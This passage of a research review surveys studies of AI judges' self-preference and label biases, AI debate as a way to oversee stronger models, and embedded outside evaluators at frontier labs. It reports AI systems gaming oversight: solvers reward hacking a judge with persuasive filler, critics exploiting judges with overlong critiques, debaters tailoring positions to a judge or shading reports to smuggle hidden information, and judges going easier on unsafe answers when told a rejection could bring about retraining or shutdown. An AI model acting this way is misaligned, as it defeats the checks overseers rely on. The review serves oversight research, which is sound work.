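Later researchers turned to questions with known answers and counted only the cases where the judge's own answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this overstates the bias. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution, so it will vote for many wrong answers, including its own. They therefore define self-preference as the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer, compared with an equally inferior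 answer from another model:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

A judge's self-preference can be measured by comparing how it rates its own wrong answer and another model's wrong answer against the same better answer. For example, when Qwen2.5-72B judged multiple-choice questions that it had got wrong, it gave its own answer a 62 per cent chance of being the better one. That figure alone overstates its bias, because it also gave other models' wrong answers about 43 per cent. Its self-preference was the difference, about 19 points.

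| Judge and task | Probability of picking its own inferior answer | Self-preference after the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, translation | 42.4% | 3.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, maths problems | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

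Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 comparisons. About 90 per cent of the apparent self-preference disappeared, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Most of the remaining self-preference was in larger models. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting did not reliably reduce it, much as tables and checklists did not remove human experts' bias.

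GPT-4's result is the most surprising, because news summaries were the task in the 2024 study. It is also among the less certain, since a summary has no single right answer. The researchers used GPT-5 to decide which summary was better, and GPT-5 may have its own biases.

### Relatives and students

A judge may also favour models from its own family, meaning a series built by one developer. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families compared answers from all four, but no judge graded its own answers. Judges from the Qwen and Yi families both favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points, measured against the support its answers got from other families' judges. Qwen answers got 62.0 per cent of the support from Qwen judges and 54.4 per cent from the others, while Yi answers got 49.7 per cent from Yi judges and 42.1 per cent from the others.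 Without this comparison, the Qwen judges would look biased and the Yi judges fair, because Qwen's answers were better.

Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. This is enough to change a ranking, since the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of one well-known leaderboard was about 1.1 points. The advantage remained when the researchers allowed for the length and quality of the answers, and when they used human graders' verdicts as a separate check on quality. That check was noisy because the two graders agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

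Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Language models assign a probability to each piece of text, and answers from a judge's own model family were about twice as predictable to it, per piece, as other answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof of cause, since models in a family may share other traits that correlate with predictable text.

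Developers also train new models on answers that an older model wrote. If the older model later judges the newer one, it may favour the newer model's answers, a bias that researchers call preference leakage. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence of this bias and warns against treating agreement between a judge and a related model as independent verification. If familiarity does drive the family effect, a model trained on the judge's answers should benefit in the same way. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training can influence self-preference.

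### Removing names and changing style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested how naming the author affects a judge's scores when style can't reveal who the author is. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. Each model chose the 20 most useful ingredients 30 times, producing 300 selections in total. The same models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. Every selection used sentences from the same list, so no judge could recognise its own wording.

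Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 4.88 against 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Adjusting for the quality of the selections and the harshness of each judge left an average advantage of 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that used two neighbouring scores for at least 81 per cent of their ratings on each criterion. Including them raised the advantage to 0.18 points, though it was not significant in an analysis that let the effect differ between judges.

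The researchers then took selections that a judge had scored almost equally and labelled each one "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised all ten judges' scores, by 0.43 points on average, while the true origin made no significant difference. In another test, with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

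These results seem to conflict with the family effect, which appeared without any labels. The difference is probably that Awuni's judges read text written by models from their own family, while Chae's read sentences that none of the models had written. If so, hiding names would remove the effect of the label but not the effect of style.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise style as well. Their judges compared answers to questions about long stories, and each answer came with a short explanation. When a judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it as its own and more likely to choose the correct answer. The same edits had much less effect when the judge was comparing two other models' answers, so clumsier wording can't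 be the main reason for the change.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but it rose. With the difference in style gone, judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with. Blinded human experts also keep their opinions, and rewriting can't hide the opinion in an answer from the judge without changing the answer itself.

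Some of the effect that the synonyms reduced may not have been self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues retested three judges on the same kind of questions. After comparison with other models' wrong answers, two showed no self-preference, and the measured self-preference of the third, Llama 4 Scout, fell from 35.3 points to 6.5.

Other labels also affect AI judges. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and ranked those labelled as a language model's lower still. Their written reasons almost never mentioned the label. A panel that checked for bias by reading those reasons would therefore miss most of it, just as the panel would learn little by asking human experts whether they feel impartial.

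A label can even override the answer a model would otherwise give. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added a line to exam questions saying that a particular person thought a given answer was right. Without the line, a small DeepSeek model answered 54 per cent of one set of medical questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when the line credited a wrong answer to a first-year medical student, and by 36 when it credited one to a board-certified physician.

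Letting the judge investigate for itself doesn't necessarily solve this. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges checked whether another system had moved a database correctly, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false warning from a supposed expert, and it rejected the work despite what it had found.

Telling a judge the consequences of its verdict can also bias it. *Context Over Content* (2026) found that AI judges mostly became more lenient about unsafe answers when told that an unfavourable verdict could lead to the retraining or shutdown of the model they were judging. A panel can avoid this by leaving the consequences out of the prompt.

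### Arguing what suits the judge

AI debaters may also adjust their position to suit the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, first asked four models for their views on 300 opinion questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They repeated and reworded each question, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They treated these answers as the models' prior beliefs, though they call this measure relatively weak.

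Before a debate, one model read a description of the judge and chose which side to argue. The researchers had written the description to clash with that model's belief. For example, a model that put doing one's duty above retribution might face a judge described as vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely argued against their own belief when they had no description.

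The description affected only the choice of side. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, played no character and was told to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that debaters tailor their position to the judge they expect, but not whether this helps them win.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea behind debate, that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But the judge picked the same side on a given question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the judge and the debaters had similar opinions, as models trained on similar text might, debaters would win more often when arguing for their own beliefs because the judge already shared them. Their arguments for those beliefs were not obviously better, since another model that compared single arguments rated the ones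 that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant.

This behaviour resembles adversarial allegiance, since in both cases the position depends on who is involved as well as on the evidence. But the psychologists in the 2013 experiment leaned toward the side that had hired them, while the debaters leaned toward the person who would decide, more like a court-appointed expert who confirms the judge's early impression. The psychologists were also supposed to give impartial scores and believed that they had. The debaters had to persuade, and they chose the easier side to argue, as a lawyer free to choose would. Carro and colleagues did not test whether arguing the other side changed a model's own view. Such a change would have been closer to allegiance.

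### How much does a better advocate help?

An AI judge that favours neither side can still decide for whichever side argues better. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about the outcome. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges, counting different settings of the same model separately, then read the facts with one argument for each side and decided who should win.

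Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. For each pair of advocates, the researchers calculated

persuadability = |wins of one advocate − wins of the other| / (2 × number of trials)

The result is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the better advocate won 58 to 70 per cent of the time. In the most uneven pairing, the better advocate won 63 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge.

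A judge may score low because it relies on its own judgment or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to tell which explanation applied. In the first, they swapped the order of the arguments. In the second, they gave the judge only an argument against the verdict it had reached without seeing either side's argument.

| AI judge | Wins for the better advocate in the most uneven pairing | Verdicts that changed when the order changed | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
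|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more reasoning) | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano looks the most independent in the first column, but it changed most of its verdicts when the order changed. The evidence of independence is stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which usually kept their verdicts when shown a one-sided argument. But Claude changed its verdict 55 per cent of the time when the prompt also included its own earlier answer, followed by a user arguing the other way. A judge that keeps its verdict when it reads an opposing argument in a file may still change it when someone seems to be disagreeing with it.

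The better advocates succeeded partly because of the substance of their arguments. When Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against itself and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case, that copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the weakest advocate, while neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, so their judgments are an uncertain standard.

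The cases had no agreed right answer, so the study can't show how often a better advocate led a judge to the wrong decision. It does show that a party who can afford a better model to write its arguments would have an advantage. But AI judges don't respond to every irrelevant feature of a case. In *Judge AI* (2026), a GPT model followed precedent when deciding whether to uphold convictions, and a sympathetic defendant made little difference.

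### The missing experiment

A researcher would test an AI model for adversarial allegiance by telling it which party had retained it as an expert while keeping the evidence the same. We found no such test, although several tests are similar.

*Loyalty Capture* (2026) examines how a model's advice depends on whom it reports to and what that person stands to gain. In one trial, a model considering whether a company should end a research programme calculated that the saving would lift the company's income past a target and earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Models in this study could openly cite such a bonus as a business reason without identifying it as a conflict of interest. But a manager's assistant has a different job from an expert who owes a court an impartial opinion.

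*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) assigns models roles that are supposed to take a side, such as defence attorney. *DLawBench* (2026) found that models giving legal advice may adopt a client's version of events or invent support for it, but in that study the client also tells the model what happened. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a test in which a user chooses between two employers, one of which made the model, so the conflict of interest involves the model's developer instead of a client.

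The missing experiment could use 100 ambiguous case files, each in four versions. Three versions would include a sentence telling the model that the prosecution had retained it, that the defence had, or that the court had appointed it. The fourth would omit that sentence, and everything else would stay the same, including an instruction to be impartial. The model would give a score, list the evidence it relied on and write a short report, and graders who had not seen the extra sentence would rate the report. Ten runs of each version would produce 4,000 opinions per model, fewer than the 4,800 labelled judgments that Chae and colleagues collected.

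Researchers could express the gap between the prosecution and defence scores as d, as in the 2013 experiment. The court-appointed version would also show whether the scores had shifted on one side or both, which that experiment could not show. Researchers would need to repeat the test with many models, because ten runs of one model don't count as ten independent experts.

They would also need to know how much the scores change when only the wording does. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) swapped the countries in otherwise identical accounts of international conflicts. Rewording the opening sentence alone made models answer inconsistently, and swapping the countries added to the inconsistency. Rewording the instruction in the case files while keeping the same client would provide a similar baseline.

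The 2013 experiment combined the client's identity with a one-sided briefing and the promise of more work, so further versions could add the briefing and the promise one at a time. For AI oversight, researchers could replace the case files with records of safety tests and name the developer, a rival or a regulator as the client. Some records should have a known right answer, so that researchers can check whether any bias makes verdicts less accurate. If the client's name alone changed the scores, a panel could leave it out, but if the briefing changed them, the panel would have to control everything the judge reads.

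## Does debate between AI systems help a weaker judge?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for the judge to answer or check alone. Their argument depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth persuasively. They treat the claim as something to test, since it could hold for some kinds of questions or judges but not others.

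### How a short debate can settle a long question

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that a fast passport service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide the last point in dispute, not compare every destination. If both debaters pick their best reply at every step, one line of argument can stand in for all the others.

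The same idea works for long calculations. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below one million. The judge can add, and can tell whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count them all. The debater must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong. The opponent points to it, and the debater has to divide that half again. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

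Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory but may take an astronomical amount of time. With a single AI system, the same judge could only verify answers that come with a short proof. The theorem assumes that the debaters can work out anything and that the judge never gets a simple check wrong.

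They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed, one per turn. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time, even though the researchers counted the liar as the winner if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits with random pixels but only between two in the debates. The debaters could hide pixels but not fake them, like the companies with safety certificates in Milgrom and Roberts's model.

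### Stories that the judge could not read

In most of the early experiments with language, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, relying on the debaters' arguments and quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) recounts the mixed results. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, longer debates between skilled people did improve it, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't. Debates between AI systems then helped judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where human judges were more accurate than AI ones.

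Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer, on all nine. On the three sets with a text hidden from the judge, debate also beat leaving the judge to answer alone. On the other six, which included maths and logic problems, debate had a small advantage over the judge alone, or none.

Hiding the text from the judge favours debate because the judge starts out knowing almost nothing. Software confirmed that each quotation came from the text, so even a judge who couldn't follow the arguments could learn something from the quotations. Giving the judge the text worked at least as well as debate. The debaters may therefore have helped mainly by finding evidence, which wouldn't help a judge who has all the evidence but can't understand it.

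Consultancy was also easy to beat because the researchers made the lone advocate defend the wrong answer half the time. When they let the advocate choose its answer, judges believed it as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates where one side chose its answer, judges caught many more of the wrong choices, though they did slightly worse when the choice was right.

### Human judges improved more than AI judges

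Real judges often start with a wrong belief rather than none. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied this with 100 pairs of rival statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. According to the first statement in one pair, American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market. According to the second, it supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably choose the second statement, which is false.

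Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The human experiments had 507 participants, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose a statement, read a debate or heard from a single AI advocate, and then chose again. Some also discussed the debate in small groups before giving a final answer.

| Human judges | Right beforehand | Right after the debate or advocate | Right after discussion |
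|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| One judge, debate on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| One judge, single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Group of people who then talked | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person who then talked with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only the individual debate and the two kinds of vote produced statistically significant gains. The single advocate made no significant difference, but this doesn't clearly show that debate works better, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the final gap of about nine points between debate and the single advocate could easily be due to chance.

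Debate also accounts for most of the weighted vote's 65.3 per cent accuracy. Carro and colleagues formed the votes by grouping answers that people had already given on their own. Those people were right about 61 per cent of the time after the debate, so voting added only a few points. Three judges with that accuracy and unrelated errors would reach the right majority about 66 per cent of the time, so the gain is about what statistics would predict. Weighting the votes by confidence made little difference (the percentages fit 72 groups, two more of which were right with weighting than without). Confidence was still somewhat informative, as judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time.

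AI judges mostly did not improve. When not told what to believe, they started with high accuracy, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that just missed significance, and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak. If so, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters in ability to learn much from them, and Gemma was too weak to follow them. The experiments didn't vary the gap in ability directly, and the gap doesn't obviously explain why people did better than Gemma.

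The researchers also instructed AI judges to adopt a true or false belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50 per cent. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of two of the five commercial models, by 7 and 10 points. But Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy when told to hold a false belief fell from 13 per cent to 8 per cent. It may have been following the instruction instead of weighing the evidence.

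### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a way to predict when an opponent will help. Each judge saw a full programming problem or visual logic puzzle and a stronger model's full answer to it. Another copy of the stronger model, the critic, examined the answer and said whether it agreed. The judge then decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison case, the judge heard only from the model that had written the answer.

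A judge that approves everything will have high accuracy if most answers are right. To avoid rewarding this, Elasky and colleagues used a measure called macro-F1. For each class of answers, right and wrong, they calculated

F1 = 2 × correctly identified / (2 × correctly identified + false alarms + misses)

and averaged the two results. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of only about 41 per cent, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

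| Model answering and criticising | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
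| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. The judge summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. Jurors make much the same mistake when they note that two experts disagree but don't ask who is right.

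The same two pairings met neither condition, so the study can't show which condition matters more. Both might only be signs of a more capable pair of models. The size of the gain also depends on the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B and its judge fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

In the three successful pairings, the judges' approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rejection rate for right answers barely changed. The mock jurors did worse, since an opposing expert made them doubt both sound and flawed research. The critic usually gave the judges something specific to test, such as an input that would make a program fail.

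Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time whether they read the whole debate or only the opening statements. On the programming problems, adding a second advocate for the proposed answer did not close the gap in the successful pairing. The benefit therefore came from the critic's independent check and not just from the extra computation.

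### Training debaters to win

Elasky and Carro used debaters that had not been trained to win, so their judges faced less pressure than they would in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout.

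One copy of the model solved a problem, and another criticised the solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained a solver with the same judge and no critic.

The solver without a critic soon began reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as it filled its solutions with text that swayed the judge without making the maths any better. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver kept its accuracy after reaching its peak. That peak was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a solver rewarded directly for right answers. Debate therefore recovered

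(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45 per cent

of the gap, or about two percentage points of accuracy. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when a solver has begun to get worse, and so can't stop training at the best moment.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of 50 to 150 words per critique restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless a rule like this restrains them. However, a critic with only 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

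An extra turn, in which the solver answered the critic, gave no advantage with the normal judge. It helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals even in the pairings with weaker judges, but they measured verdicts, not the effects of training.

Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on maths. According to Kenton and colleagues, their solver became more accurate, but their critic increasingly misled the judge. One difference is that Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the opposite results, so it is too early to say that debate training generally prevents reward hacking.

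### Who picks the sides, and what they may say

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose what to argue for, and even to agree with each other. They contrasted this with legal argument, where each lawyer's side is fixed in advance. Most experimenters have nevertheless made AI debate more like a trial by assigning the sides, because they need somebody to defend the wrong answer.

Elasky's critic was free to agree with the answer, which made it more like a second reader of an X-ray than an opposing expert. Kenton's critic could also agree but had no incentive to, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, while another told it to make the strongest case against the solution. It conceded often early in training but rarely by the end, and it behaved the same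 under both instructions. English expert witnesses face a similar but milder conflict between their duty and their pay. They aren't trained on thousands of small rewards, but the result suggests that an oversight panel should check what a critic gains by objecting before relying on instructions to be fair.

Kenton and colleagues also used known answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned slowly, even though it could learn to recognise wrong solutions. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too inconsistent, for the critic to learn much from them.

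Courts assign sides and also limit what each side can argue. O'Keefe points out in *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* that American courts admit relevant evidence by default but make many exceptions, often because people are bad at weighing certain kinds of evidence. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. Other rules restrict evidence about a person's character, statements made outside court, and attempts to discredit a witness by mentioning past convictions or religious beliefs.

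To apply these rules to AI debate, O'Keefe suggests either training debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument or having a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees them. A mediator seems safer when the judge is easily swayed, because a judge who has to decide whether to exclude an argument has already read it. But the mediator could also make mistakes, which debaters might learn to exploit. A commenter on O'Keefe's post adds that evidence law deals with questions such as whether someone committed a crime, so not all of it will carry over. The word limits in Kenton's experiment are a simple rule of this kind, and the software that checked quotations in the reading experiments partly served the purpose of a rule against forged evidence.

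Rules against false or prejudicial statements still leave debaters free to choose among true ones. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, model a debater that reports a series of probabilities. The opponent can challenge any of them, but the judge rejects a report only if it is off by more than a fixed margin. The debater can therefore shade each report slightly to convey information unrelated to the question, and still win. The amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the final verdict is correct. Psychologists who round up doubtful items on the PCL-R use the same freedom. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also check for small discrepancies that persist over several rounds.

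### Arguments too long to check

In the prime-counting example, the opponent must be able to work out which half of the range contains the false count. In practice, a debater may defend a false conclusion with an argument whose mistake nobody can find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments arose naturally in experiments.

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion that rests on 100 smaller claims, one of which is false, and each claim would take a month to check. The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but has time to check only one claim, so it has a 1 per cent chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the liar wins. The original theory avoided this problem by assuming that an honest debater could carry out an exponentially long calculation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety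 via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of work, even against a liar with vastly more computing power. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, which gives up much of the advantage of examining only one disputed point.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks the conclusion into smaller claims, and the estimator estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

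In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the conclusion needs all of them and they are independent, the chance that it holds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 per cent

so the prover has not established it. To rescue the argument, the prover would have to show that a particular probability is wrong and in which direction. A prover that doesn't know where the mistake is can't do this reliably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth, with not much more computing than the prover uses. The estimator no longer has to find the mistake, because the burden of proof is now on the prover. Shin's arbitrator did something similar by ruling against the better-informed party when neither side produced any evidence.

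Some sound arguments will fail as well. Suppose all 100 claims are true, and the estimator lowers its probability for each from 99.9 to 99 per cent. The chance that the conclusion holds then falls from 90 to 37 per cent. The prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one where small changes in these probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. A programmer might provide one by running many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any single test hardly matters. In July 2026 the researchers published a corrected definition of stability, after three of them found an error in the main theorem.

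When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the conclusion even if it is true. An oversight panel using this method would therefore deny approval to a developer with a long and delicate argument for a model's safety, even if nobody could find a flaw in the argument. That seems acceptable when approving a dangerous model would be much worse than delaying a safe one.

### Judges who share a blind spot

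These guarantees assume that the judge gets the simplest questions right. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debate becomes vulnerable when the judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards those errors. Voudouris proposes debate by jury, in which several people judge the same debate. Irving and colleagues had suggested a majority vote for the same reason.

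A jury helps only if its members tend to make different mistakes. The table gives the chance that a majority is right when each judge has the same chance of being right and decides independently.

| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |

When most people would get a question wrong, a larger jury is more likely to get it wrong too. If 60 per cent of potential jurors would fall for a misleading argument, adding jurors makes it more likely that the majority will. An honest debater would have to lower that percentage, for example by showing jurors why the argument is misleading.

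Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges, giving some members a true belief about the topic and others a false one. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its final accuracy under any voting or discussion rule. Discussion among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 mostly produced conformity. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent, and accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. In these panels, minority judges were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one, though the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers controlled for confidence.

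Panels that combined different AI models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58 to 64 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of panels of seven identical models from 51 to 48 per cent. Members of the mixed panels were also given different personal backgrounds to adopt, so the improvement may not have come from using different models. Carro and colleagues did not test mixed panels that voted without discussion. Their results for people suggest that this might work at least as well.

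The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has proposed changing debate so that an argument must hold up even if the judge makes some errors. The critic could overturn the judge's answers on a small share of questions, say 1 per cent, and the other debater would win only if their argument still held up. If the judge is wrong on no more than 1 per cent of questions, no conclusion could then depend on those errors.

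It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring a judge's accuracy. A judge might be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions people ordinarily ask but on most of the questions trained debaters raise, because the debaters have learned where the judge makes errors. Its accuracy on ordinary questions would then be falsely reassuring. Carro's debaters argued for assigned statements and did not know what the judges believed, so even the panels that shared a false belief never faced an opponent that was looking for it.

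## How independent are the outside evaluators of frontier AI today?

Debate between AI systems is still mainly a subject of research, and for now people do much of the outside checking of the strongest models. In the autumn of 2026, some of them began working in the developers' offices as embedded evaluators, meaning third-party evaluators with continuing access to a developer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations that would do similar work at the company. The developers chose whom to invite and decide what to show them.

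### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to METR, these companies also gave it access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for use. Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment of the company but did use free tokens, mostly to analyse data. METR's funding comes from elsewhere, and it announced in *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The free tokens matter less than the access, because METR could buy tokens itself but can't buy access to a company's internal records.

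OpenAI's four evaluators are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Like METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and desks. Philanthropy has helped to fund much of this kind of work, but an article in Tech Policy Press calls that support "unpredictable and insufficient".

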